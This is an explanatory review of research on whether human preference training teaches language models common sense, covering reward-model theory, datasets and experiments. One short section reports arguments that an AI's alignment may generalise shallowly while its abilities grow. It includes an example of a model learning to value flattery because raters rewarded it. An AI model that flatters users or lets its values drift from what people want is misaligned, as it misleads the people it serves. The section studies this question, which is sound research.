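In this simplified picture, a pretrained model has a fixed set S of skills, called circuits, each of which turns a question into an answer. The model forms an internal representation of the question, and a routing rule uses it to pick a skill or to set the probability of picking each one. Post-training can change the representations and the routing but cannot add skills, an assumption that several experiments support. Post-training aims to maximise the average value of the answers, where value covers correctness, readability, style and anything else that matters. This setting is favourable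 to preference training because the model already has the skills and only has to learn when to use them.

Possible questions far outnumber skills or representations, so the model cannot treat each question individually. The routing rule treats any two questions with the same representation alike.

Zhao and colleagues compare this to an election in which the skills are the candidates and the questions are the voters. Each question ranks the skills by how well they answer it. Questions with the same representation form an electoral district, and training picks a winner for each district. Voting researchers already knew that elections can produce bad outcomes when ballots record the order of preferences but not their strength. They measure the damage as distortion, the value of the best possible outcome divided by the value of the outcome the voting method picks.

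RLHF corresponds to a voting method called the Borda count, a result that Zhao and colleagues take from earlier research. On each ballot, a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it, and the candidate with the most points overall wins. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish between the questions, so it gives each skill a single score. After training, the number of wins it predicts for each skill equals the number in the data. Skills with more wins therefore have higher scores, which puts them in the same order as the Borda count.

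### A worked example

An example adapted from Zhao and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. A user asks whether to walk or drive to a bakery, a postbox and a car wash, each 50 metres away. The first two questions are ordinary and the third is a trick. Suppose the model represents all three the same way, as a short trip that could be walked or driven.

It has three skills. The first is to answer from the surface cue, the short distance, and recommend walking. The second is to check the premise by spelling out what the errand requires before answering. The third is to object that distance is the wrong thing to consider, which is useless for the bakery and the postbox but right for the car wash. Checking always leads to a good answer, but it loses a tenth of a point because the user has more to read.

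| Skill | Bakery | Postbox | Car wash | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the surface cue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Check the premise first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Object | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Checking has the highest total value, but the surface cue wins the Borda count. The surface cue comes first on two questions and last on one, for 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points, while checking comes second every time, for 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A reward model trained on these comparisons, all of which are correct, would give the surface cue a score of about 0.47, checking 0 and objecting −0.47. If the assistant starts out using each skill equally often and the RLHF penalty is weak (β = 0.1), it learns to answer from the surface cue about 99 per cent of the time. The average value of its answers is about 0.67, compared with 0.9 if it always checked.

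The comparisons omit the margins: checking loses by only 0.1 on each ordinary question and beats the surface cue by 0.9 on the trick question. If checking were worth 0.1 on every question instead of 0.9, all the comparisons would stay the same, but the surface cue would be the best skill, with a total of 2 against 0.3 for checking. Since the data are identical in both cases, no training method that uses only comparisons can choose the best skill in both.

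Adding more trick questions doesn't solve the problem. If a share f of the questions are tricks, the surface cue earns an average of 2(1 − f) Borda points per question, checking earns 1 and objecting earns 2f. The surface cue therefore scores highest when f is below one half, and objecting scores highest when f is above it. Checking never scores highest on its own, although it is the most valuable skill whenever f is between 0.1 and 0.9. Adding examples similar to the failed one, the remedy that Choi criticised, would eventually turn a model that never questions a premise into one that always does.

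The problem would disappear if the model could tell the questions apart. It could then answer the first two directly and object to the third, for a total of 3, and correct comparisons would be enough to teach it to do so. But a model that treats the car wash question like the bakery question may well know that the car has to be at the car wash, and just not apply that fact.

### How far the theorem reaches

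The general theorem covers every pretrained model and every method of training on comparisons. For each combination, there is some way of assigning values to answers that makes the trained model fall short of the best possible result by a large factor:

best achievable average value ÷ average value after training ≥ c × √|S|,

where |S| is the number of skills and c is a fixed constant. If one model has four times as many skills as another, this lower limit on the worst-case loss is twice as large. To prove this, Zhao and colleagues divide the questions into groups that any trained model must treat in much the same way, and then choose the values so that each group needs a different skill. Earlier research had traced similar losses to disagreement among raters. Here the raters agree completely, and the loss comes from the format of the data and the model's limited ability to tell questions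 apart.

This worst-case result proves that a bad case exists for every model and method, but it leaves open whether everyday common sense is one. Zhao and colleagues think the danger is greatest for cautious strategies, which are rarely the best choice for a single question but do well across all questions.

Their main example is backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a problem and goes back over its reasoning. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics and reasoning problems, the vast majority of backtracking was unnecessary, but a model can't easily tell in advance when it will be needed. Zhao and colleagues then took 50 questions and chose two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This supports the argument's claim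 that caution loses on easy questions. But every answer was correct, so the test doesn't measure how often caution would win when the direct answer is wrong. Human raters might also choose differently.

One way to avoid the problem is to tell raters to declare a tie unless one answer is much better. In the errand example, checking would then tie for first place on every question and win the Borda count with 4.5 points, against 3 for the surface cue and 1.5 for objecting. Zhao and colleagues think this works only for a narrow range of tasks, where a rough standard of success is good enough.

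They consider numerical scores more promising. Raters might flag especially poor answers or record how strongly they prefer one answer to another. A small number of scores is enough to keep the loss below a fixed limit, because that number grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of skills. Companies that reduce the strength of preferences to "chosen" and "rejected" therefore discard the kind of information that would help most.

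Developers who know a good strategy can also instruct raters to reward it directly. Needing to know the strategy is a serious limitation when nobody knows which one will work, but less so for the car-wash question, where "reward answers that consider what the errand requires" is an obvious instruction. Developers could also let the model do its checking before it writes the reply and show raters only the reply. Readers would then spend no time on the checking, and the direct answer would lose its small advantage.

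How often raters choose one option over another can also reveal how strongly they prefer it. Suppose they choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the values in the table as scores. They would then prefer the surface cue to checking only 52.5 per cent of the time for the bakery, but prefer checking to the surface cue 71 per cent of the time for the car wash. Checking would win with 3.6 expected Borda points, against 3.1 for the surface cue and 2.4 for objecting.

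Earlier researchers reached optimistic conclusions about RLHF by assuming this kind of hesitation. Zhao and colleagues doubt that hesitation is a reliable guide in practice, since a rater may be certain that one answer is tidier even though tidiness hardly matters. They also prove that under a different but equally natural pattern of hesitation, the worst-case loss can still grow in proportion to the number of skills.

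The theorem therefore undermines the claim that more comparisons will always be enough. It does not rule out other kinds of human feedback, including some that take raters only slightly more effort.

### Features that occur together

Real preference datasets contain only a small sample of possible comparisons, so a reward model has to score answers that no one has rated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a causal question. A reward model generalises well if it relies on the features that caused raters to choose an answer, rather than on features that tended to accompany them.

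They set out conditions that together are enough for a reward model to predict choices between new answers. The first, consistency, is that the recorded choice is the one the rater would make when shown that pair. The second, no confounding, is that no hidden factor influences both which pairs a rater sees and which answers the rater prefers. Doctors, for instance, may ask specialist questions, get replies full of medical terms, and like those replies because of their medical training. A reward model might then wrongly predict that everyone likes medical terms. Confounding can easily occur when a company asks users to compare answers to their own questions.

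The other two conditions concern the underlying features of prompts and answers, such as topic, correctness and tone. Latent sufficiency requires that some set of these features captures everything that affects the choice. Overlap requires that every combination of the features in that set has some chance of appearing in the data. Suppose the only short trips in a dataset are errands that people can do on foot. Developers then can't tell from the data whether "walk" is the right answer because the trip is short or because it doesn't require the car. To separate the two, they need examples of short trips that require the car, such as going to wash it, and trips to the car wash that don't, such as going to buy a gift card.

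To measure the effect of poor overlap, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each answer from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for how well it follows instructions. They determined the preferred answer in each pair with a formula that weights truthfulness at one quarter and following instructions at three quarters. They then trained reward models on sets of pairs in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees. The table shows the percentage of new pairs that each model judged correctly.

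| Correlation between the two qualities in training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs with the same correlation | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| New pairs with a negative correlation | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

Accuracy drops steadily as the training correlation rises on pairs where the qualities tend to conflict. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Accuracy on familiar kinds of pairs hardly changes, so a developer who tested only on those would miss the problem. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the problem could affect real datasets. A formula produced all the preferences, so careless raters can't explain the drop.

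A second experiment tested confounding with a dataset in which raters judged one part for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The harmlessness part consists largely of attempts to get harmful answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar specified which standard their reward models should apply, then tested them on swapped cases, such as judging the helpfulness of answers to harmful requests. When each standard had appeared with only one kind of prompt in training, all three designs scored just under 55 per cent on the swapped cases. Mixing the standards and prompts in training improved the scores, and so did using designs that learn to describe an answer separately from judging it.

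These results suggest that developers should choose pairs that differ in only one feature, instead of just collecting more of whatever users produce. This would help with known confusions, such as the one between distance and needing the car. It can't cover all of everyday life, because each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations, and thirty features give more than a billion.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a reward model may generalise well without meeting them. It usually starts from a pretrained language model, which might already give more weight to a trip's purpose than to its length. As with the million candidate rules, preference data can teach much more to a model that already weighs features sensibly.

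### Do abilities generalise further than values?

AI safety researchers make a related argument about what a model will learn to do well in unfamiliar situations. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that an AI's abilities will at some point start to generalise far beyond its training, while its alignment with human wishes will prove shallow and fail to keep up. Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but it gave them desires for things like food and sex, not a desire to spread their genes. When people became able to invent contraception, they used it, even though it limited how many genes they passed on.

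Supporters of this view point out that a model can correct mistaken beliefs by seeing what happens when it acts on them. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with 2. When it uses such an answer in a program, the program gives bad results, and a capable model can trace the error and fix it. Values have no such outside check. If raters reward flattery along with kindness, a model may come to value both, and no failed calculation will show that valuing flattery is a mistake.

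Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope argue the opposite, that alignment generalises further than abilities. People usually find it easier to know what they want than how to achieve it. For example, someone can oppose an engineered plague without knowing how to make one. They conclude that if a model can learn human preferences at all, it can learn preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a model would keep acting on those preferences as it becomes more independent and discovers new options. Millidge and Pope's argument is more convincing while people are still checking what the model does.

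Common sense falls on both sides of this divide. Knowledge of objects is an ability, and its errors show up in physical results. For example, a robot that walks to the car wash without the car cannot wash the car. A chatbot rarely gets this correction because the user discovers the mistake after the conversation has ended. Norms are closer to values. No physical fact makes it rude to phone a stranger at three in the morning, so a model can learn that it is rude only from people, through what they write or how they rate its answers. Human feedback therefore matters most for norms, where raters' mistakes are also hardest to detect.

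## Training experiments with small datasets

The claim that common sense does not generalise from small datasets rests partly on an experiment by Kejriwal and Shen (2020). In *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, they trained a language model on the practice questions of one common-sense test and then tested it on questions from another. They expected a model with common sense to do almost as well on the second test, but theirs did much worse. They also call common-sense reasoning "an innately human ability", which their experiment did not test. Later experiments with small datasets have had much better results, and researchers now disagree mainly about what the models in those experiments learned.

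### From one common-sense test to another

The 2020 experiment used RoBERTa, a model that is tiny by current standards. All five tests are multiple choice. In aNLI, the model reads two observations and picks the event that best explains them. In HellaSwag, it reads about a scene, such as two men fencing on a platform, and picks one of four continuations. PIQA covers practical tasks, such as whether to remove soap scum from a shower door with dryer sheets or bed sheets. Social IQA covers people's motives and feelings, and CycIC covers general matters, such as which of five things is usually the biggest. The training sets range from 6,570 questions for CycIC to 169,654 for aNLI.

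The table shows the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly. Each row is a training set and each column a test.

| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQA | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 81.9 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 53.1 | 44.2 |
| HellaSwag | 68.1 | 83.5 | 69.9 | 51.5 | 35.1 |
| PIQA | 68.0 | 56.4 | 75.6 | 51.0 | 37.1 |
| Social IQA | 68.8 | 60.4 | 68.7 | 76.9 | 50.8 |
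| CycIC | 62.8 | 49.0 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 81.1 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 | 33 | 20 |

Kejriwal and Shen measured the drop as a share of the score that the model gets when it trains and tests on the same benchmark:

performance loss = (same-benchmark accuracy − cross-benchmark accuracy) / same-benchmark accuracy.

Training on HellaSwag instead of CycIC lowered the model's score on CycIC from 81.1 to 35.1, a loss of 57 per cent. The smallest loss, 7 per cent, was on PIQA after training on aNLI. Training on a test with a broad range of topics helped little more than training on a narrow one. Kejriwal and Shen conclude that the model had partly learned the quirks of each dataset, and suspect that it sometimes favoured certain options regardless of the question.

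These percentages understate how well the model did because they don't account for guessing. After training on aNLI, RoBERTa scored 70.2 per cent on PIQA, where guessing gives 50. Training on PIQA itself beats guessing by 26 points, so RoBERTa kept about 20 of those points. Across all twenty combinations, the share it kept ranges from a quarter to almost four fifths. Some general ability carried over, but the experiment can't show whether RoBERTa learned it from the training questions or already had it from pretraining. Some of the questions are also poor tests of common sense. For example, the answer to one PIQA item depends on whether the filling of a hard taco goes "into" or "onto" the shell.

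As models grew, developers largely stopped training a separate copy on thousands of answers for each test. They now usually give one general model many tests. Kejriwal and Shen's 2020 result is for RoBERTa, a small model that needed such training before it could take a test at all. The concern it raised is still relevant, since ChatGPT answered one version of the clothes-drying question correctly and failed the next. But Kejriwal and Shen trained RoBERTa on correct answers, so their result leaves open what a model can learn from comparisons between answers.

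### Pairs about things that fly

*It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, September 2025) used preference pairs to teach a model to deal with an ambiguous "it". Suppose a helicopter, an owl and a drum have come up in a conversation, and the user asks "Why can it fly?" A person rules out the drum, then either explains both the helicopter and the owl or asks which one the user means. If only a helicopter and a drum have come up, the reply should be about the helicopter.

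Ellinger and Groh built 279 test conversations of these two kinds around eight properties from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. These included being able to fly, swim or climb trees, and being sweet, loud or made of wood. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, handled between 90 and 98 per cent of the clear cases correctly, depending on the language. When two candidates were sensible, it scored between 4 and 15 per cent, because it usually explained one and ignored the other. Its choice depended heavily on the order of the candidates. In English, it picked whichever came third 47 per cent of the time and whichever came second only 17 per cent.

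The researchers then trained Llama with DPO on 1,388 pairs of replies in five languages, all but 30 about things that can fly. Each pair contained an incorrect reply from Llama and a better one from another model. On the seven properties other than flight, the share of ambiguous questions that Llama handled correctly rose from 13.46 to 96.45 per cent.

The scoring makes this gain look larger than it is, because a request for clarification always counts as correct. A model that replied "Which one do you mean?" to everything would score 100 per cent without having learned that drums can't fly. After training, 60 per cent of the replies were requests for clarification, 36 per cent were hedged and only 4 per cent were direct answers. Before training, 92 per cent were direct answers.

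A stricter measure counts only replies that mention every sensible candidate and nothing else. Llama's share of such replies rose from about 4 to 41 per cent. This was roughly twice the share for Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large and had the best overall score without this training. A model has to use the fact that drums can't fly to leave out the drum consistently, so this part of the gain does involve common sense. Llama also stopped favouring particular positions and picked each of the three about a third of the time.

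The model almost certainly had the facts before training. In the clear cases in English, 94 per cent of its original replies mentioned only the one sensible candidate. The training taught it to apply those facts to a harder question and to act on the result.

The training also made the model worse at clear cases, where it now often hedged or asked which thing the user meant even though only one made sense. Only nine of the 1,388 pairs contained a clear case, so the model had hardly any examples of when not to ask, and it overgeneralised. We would expect this from the routing theorem if the model can't tell clear questions from ambiguous ones. Ellinger and Groh recommend adding more clear cases to the training data.

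They also asked the trained model to define ambiguous words without context. A reply passes if it gives more than one meaning or points out the ambiguity. Training barely changed the pass rate in English, from 96.95 to 97.63 per cent, but raised it from 15 to 98 per cent in French, from 7 to almost 100 in Russian, and from 5 to 84 in Chinese. Pairs about flying can't have taught the model the second meanings of Russian words. It more probably learned to mention meanings it already knew in languages where it had usually left them out. When the prompt asked for simple language, the English pass rate fell slightly after training, from 64 to 61 per cent.

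Ellinger and Groh did not get the same effect by instructing another model, GPT-4o, to try to resolve the ambiguity with common sense first and to ask for clarification if that failed. Its score on the English questions with two candidates fell from 81 to 44 per cent, because it often chose one candidate and left out the other.

The experiment shows what a model can learn from comparisons, but other models wrote the preferred replies, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from ordinary raters. Ellinger and Groh cite earlier research that attributes the original fault to RLHF. Raters usually judge a single reply, so they rarely see the benefit of a follow-up question, and they often favour long answers that try to cover everything.

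### A filter trained on 10,000 human judgements

An older experiment, *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021), did use human judgements. Choi's group used GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, to write 165,000 events, such as "X starts running". A smaller version of GPT-3 then added causes and consequences, such as "X gets in shape", which gave about 6.5 million common-sense statements. People judged a small sample and accepted 78.5 per cent, compared with 86.8 per cent for ATOMIC, a collection of similar statements written by people.

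To improve the collection, the researchers had people accept or reject 10,000 of the machine's statements, and trained a classifier, called a critic, on 8,000 of these judgements, far fewer than the millions of comparisons used to train WorldPM, a recent preference model. They then used the critic to score the whole collection and discarded the lowest-scoring statements. Raters accepted 88.4 per cent of the 5.1 million highest-scoring statements and 96.4 per cent of the top 2.5 million. This smallest version was more accurate than the human-written collection and about four times as large.

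West and colleagues tested whether the critic had learned to do more than recognise clumsy sentences. They used average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks acceptable statements above unacceptable ones. The full critic scored 94.0, against 79.3 for a random ranking. A version that could judge the event and the consequence separately, but not whether they fit together, scored 87.1. So roughly half of the improvement came from spotting faults such as awkward wording, and the other half from spotting mismatches between the two, such as concluding that X is wearing a shirt because X cannot find it.

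The judgements also helped a model trained on the filtered statements. The researchers trained GPT-2 XL, which is about a hundred times smaller than GPT-3, on different versions of the collection, and raters judged its inferences about new events.

| Model and training data | Inferences accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no extra training | 45.1 |
| GPT-3, no extra training | 73.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, all machine-written statements | 78.4 |
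| GPT-2 XL, human-written statements | 81.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, best 2.5 million machine-written statements | 87.5 |

Training on the unfiltered statements made GPT-2 XL slightly better than the model family that generated them, perhaps because GPT-2 XL could specialise. Filtering added another nine points, although it removed more than half of the data.

A critic trained on a few thousand human judgements gave useful scores to millions of statements that no person had checked, which is strong evidence against the broadest form of the small-data claim. However, the statements came from GPT-3's pretraining, and the judgements only determined which ones to keep. The judges also accepted or rejected each statement on its own, so they could reject two bad answers, whereas a comparison would have required them to prefer one. The experiment covered seven kinds of cause and effect in short sentences,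 so it tests whether a model knows common-sense facts, but not whether it would apply them in a conversation.

### Learning from two weak answers

Preference pairs can be useful even when both answers are poor. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (July 2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, even if it could already write a better answer than either.

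One experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B on the number of bold headings in a reply. The model normally wrote 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate replies with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO to make it prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Training it to prefer two to three lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at about six. The model trained to prefer three to two had learned that more headings are better, but not when to stop. A rater who prefers three headings to two presumably doesn't want eighty-one, so a simple comparison can teach a model something the rater never intended.

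A larger experiment applied the idea to ordinary answers. The researchers started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had undergone supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For each of about 271,000 prompts, they treated an answer from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters as better than one from a Qwen model half its size, without checking either answer. After DPO on these pairs, Tülu's average score on eleven standard tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The Qwen model that wrote the preferred answers averaged only 57.5. Training on Tülu's original preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge, had produced an average of 63.0.

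Geng and colleagues also proved that this works in a simplified setting. Represent each model as an arrow of length 1, with θ* for a perfect model, c for the model that writes the chosen answers and r for the one that writes the rejected answers. A model's quality is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and θ*. Write this as α_c for the chosen model and α_r for the rejected one. Preference training moves the student in the direction c − r, and the part of that movement that points towards the perfect model is

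(c − r) · θ* = α_c − α_r.

This is positive whenever the chosen model is better than the rejected one, even if both are bad. The rest of the movement comes from the two models' errors. When there are many dimensions, these errors are usually almost at right angles to the student's own, so they do little harm if training stops in time.

The argument assumes that the models' errors are mostly unrelated, which may not be true of common-sense errors. If both weak models recommend walking to the car wash, training on that pair of answers can teach differences in tone or detail, but not that the car has to be at the car wash. The dataset was large, it ranked answers by model size instead of human ratings, and none of the eleven tests is specifically about common sense. Geng and colleagues also found exceptions. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer a very large Qwen model's answers to those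 of a somewhat smaller one, perhaps because the training made good answers less likely.

### Adding knowledge or selecting it

Each of these results could mean that post-training gave the models new common sense, or that it taught them to use what they had already learned in pretraining. The second explanation resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, which researchers at Meta and several universities proposed in 2023. They fine-tuned a large base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no preference training, and the resulting model, LIMA, was a capable assistant. They suggested that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

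In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) write that pretraining gives models "vast commonsense knowledge", but they think it leaves models with a shallow understanding of what people intend. In their view, RLHF does more than adjust style, because it is an attempt to infer the goal behind people's choices.

The delta learning results mostly favour selection. Tülu's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 76.0 to 81.5 per cent when the preferred answers came from a Llama model that scored 75.7 per cent. Tülu could hardly have learned its mathematics from a model that was no better at it. In the best run, which used the Qwen pairs, Tülu's score for following open-ended instructions rose from 12.2 to 36.1, while its score for recalling facts rose only from 29.6 to 31.7.

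Misra, Vinod and Dai published a more direct test, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, in November 2026. They fine-tuned a small base model, OLMo-2-1B, on worked solutions from GSM8K. For some versions of the model, they used a program to put errors into the solutions, such as multiplying where the solution should divide, and carry them through to the end. The researchers then trained each version further by reinforcement learning, with a verifiable reward for correct final answers.

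Fine-tuning on correct solutions gave 43.6 per cent accuracy, and fine-tuning on fully corrupted ones gave 13.8 per cent, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. After reinforcement learning, both models reached about 60 per cent. A model fine-tuned on just eight three-line sums with random answers, such as "655 + 115 = 26", reached 69.3 per cent after reinforcement learning. Without fine-tuning, reinforcement learning reached only 35 per cent.

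Eight wrong sums can't teach a model arithmetic, so they must have taught it how to lay out a solution. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis for learning from examples. Misra and colleagues conclude that models learn form from fine-tuning and learn how to reason through reinforcement learning, which would make reinforcement learning much more than superficial. But the base model already solved 22 per cent of the problems on a single attempt, so reinforcement learning may have made an existing ability more reliable instead of creating a new one.

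Their result doesn't transfer directly to everyday advice, where raters would have to do the checking. A rater who notices that the car must be at the car wash gives a signal much like the mathematical check, but one who rewards a friendly tone mainly teaches form. The critic that West and colleagues trained shows that people can give a useful signal when they judge short statements one at a time, and only on whether each makes sense.

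The hypothesis also supports the sceptics less than its name suggests. In the experiment with ambiguous questions, training on fewer than 1,400 pairs greatly changed how a model used facts it already had. A model that starts to rule out the drum has changed more than its style, even if it always knew that drums can't fly. However, selecting among known facts can't supply one that pretraining left out.

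### What preference training costs

Preference training might also make common sense worse. Researchers call the loss of existing abilities during alignment the "alignment tax". In an early example, InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by applying RLHF to GPT-3, did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including HellaSwag. OpenAI greatly reduced the losses by mixing next-token prediction on pretraining text into the RLHF stage.

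The size of the alignment tax, the loss of general ability after preference training, depends on the model and the data. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, trained two models with DPO on human preferences for harmless answers. Across five tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and following instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost an average of 5.4 points and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.5.

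The researchers then trained on only the 5 per cent of pairs they expected to do the least damage, which cut Llama's loss to 0.9 points. A random 5 per cent cut it to 1.1, so most of the reduction came from using fewer pairs. Selection made more difference to the model's accuracy at telling which answer people preferred, which rose by 10.8 points with the selected pairs, 7.0 with the random ones and 8.7 with the full dataset. The most harmful pairs were those where the original model already strongly favoured one answer, whether or not people preferred it too. Training on such pairs either repeats what the model has already learned or forces it to reverse a strong tendency, and Kim and colleagues argue that both disturb its other abilities.

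An average score can hide a severe loss in one skill. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 549 preference pairs about company filings, most of which favoured long, detailed answers. The model stayed as good at extracting details from a document and lost 3.5 points at calling software tools, but it lost 30 points at sorting questions into five categories, where the reply should be only a label.

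Yuan's study also shows that a change of format can look like lost knowledge. Partway through training, a strict scoring program marked only 62 per cent of the extracted details as correct, because the model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Accepting both forms raised the score to 99 per cent. None of these tasks tests common sense, but the same mistake could affect any common-sense test that expects answers in a fixed form.

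In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) measured common sense in four small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on harmful answers to remove most of their safety training. They then trained one copy of each model on about 70,000 preference pairs from a human-supervised dataset, and another on six to eleven times fewer pairs that a program had generated and scored. For both copies, they used a version of DPO that aims for safety and helpfulness together. The tests included HellaSwag and WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank problems that require common sense. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

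| Model and test | Before preference training | Human-supervised pairs | Automatic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HellaSwag | 56.3 | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B, HellaSwag | 44.7 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, HellaSwag | 46.6 | 46.8 | 48.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, HellaSwag | 51.0 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, WinoGrande | 69.9 | 69.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B, WinoGrande | 60.3 | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, WinoGrande | 60.5 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
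| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, WinoGrande | 64.3 | 64.6 | 63.7 |

The human-supervised pairs changed no score by as much as one point, so they neither damaged nor improved these models' common sense, as we would expect if the sceptics' claim about alignment were right. The automatic pairs raised all four HellaSwag scores by about two to four points and had mixed effects on WinoGrande. Saha and colleagues don't explain the gains. The same pairs lowered all four models' scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, by 1 to 5 points.

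These models had already been through their developers' post-training, so the scores show only the effect of additional preference training. The preference pairs also concerned safety and helpfulness, not everyday reasoning. Both tests supply the possible answers, so they can't measure whether a model has become more or less likely to mention the relevant fact in its own replies.

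## Training experiments with millions of human judgements

Small datasets may mostly teach a model to use what it already knows, but much larger ones might teach it more. Paying raters for millions of comparisons is expensive, so researchers who want that many usually look for judgements people have already made for another purpose, such as upvotes and downvotes on answers in internet forums.

### Votes from internet forums

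In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on forum votes. For each question, they picked two answers at random and counted the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. They trained the models to predict the preferred answer, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

To choose a source, the researchers trained separate copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on Quora, Reddit and StackExchange, a professional question-and-answer platform, using 800,000 pairs from each. Another copy was trained only on StackExchange's mathematics forum. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the better answer higher, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, for comparison. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The first test uses choices by visitors to a chatbot website, the second compares correct answers with incorrect ones, and the other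 three are mixed collections.

| Test | Quora | Reddit | StackExchange, all topics | StackExchange, mathematics only | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' choices | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Correct answers | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 75.4 |

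Votes on mathematics alone transferred almost as well as votes on every topic. A model can't learn how to wash a car or comfort a friend from votes on integrals, so it must have learned something more general, such as preferring answers that are correct and address the question. It could then apply that standard to subjects it had learned in pretraining. If so, comparisons don't have to cover every ordinary situation to be useful. But a preference for clear, complete answers would transfer just as well, and it wouldn't help with the car-wash question.

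### What improved with more votes

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues collected about 15 million pairs from StackExchange and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once. They measured progress on twelve test sets of three kinds.

The first kind tests whether a model can detect flawed answers. Some answers contain a factual error that the test's makers inserted, while others are well written but incomplete or off topic. Models of all three sizes improved steadily, and their loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same percentage.

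The second kind of test measures whether a model can tell which of two answers is factually correct, or meets a definite requirement, in areas such as mathematics, programming and specialist knowledge. Results depended on the size of the model. The smallest didn't improve on any of the six tests. The middle one improved slightly on two but got worse on harder ones, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only the largest improved on all six. All three models trained on the same votes, so the difference must come from how much each could learn from them, since a vote for a correct proof is more useful to a model that can already follow the proof.

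The third kind measures agreement with subjective preferences, which did not improve with more training data at any model size. The preferences came from chatbot users, trained raters and GPT-4. Raters often disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can predict their preferences. Wang and colleagues also suspect a mismatch in style, because their models came to favour shorter answers while many chatbot users prefer long ones. When they corrected for length and formatting, the largest model predicted users' choices better than the mid-sized one, but more training data still didn't help.

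None of these test sets measures common sense directly. The tests of flawed answers come closest, since a reply that recommends walking to the car wash can be well written and still miss the point. A model that gets better at spotting inserted errors might also get better at spotting that one, but nobody tested this.

The results support one of the optimists' claims, that more comparisons can weaken a bad shortcut. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82 per cent of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57 per cent of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. It had learned to favour length more than the voters did. As training continued, its accuracy on the second group rose while its accuracy on the first stayed about the same. Pairs that contradict the shortcut are a minority, so a training set must be large to contain enough of them.

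After about 12.6 million pairs, the largest model's loss suddenly dropped. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model had found a more general way to represent preferences, but a single drop in one training run is weak evidence for that.

The forum votes also made later training on human ratings more effective. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 7,000 expert comparisons picked the correct answer to mathematics problems 69.9 per cent of the time, or 77.2 per cent if it had first been trained on the forum votes. With a dataset of 800,000 comparisons, training on the votes first raised the score from 79.4 to 83.0 per cent.

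Fifteen million pairs is still a small dataset compared with those used for pretraining. The pairs contain about 30 billion tokens of text, one five-hundredth of what Meta used for Llama 3, and the votes, at one bit each, add up to less than two megabytes. Wang and colleagues think far more pairs could be collected, but they don't expect this to solve the problem with subjective preferences. For those, they recommend better ways of collecting judgements.

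### Delphi, a model of everyday moral judgement

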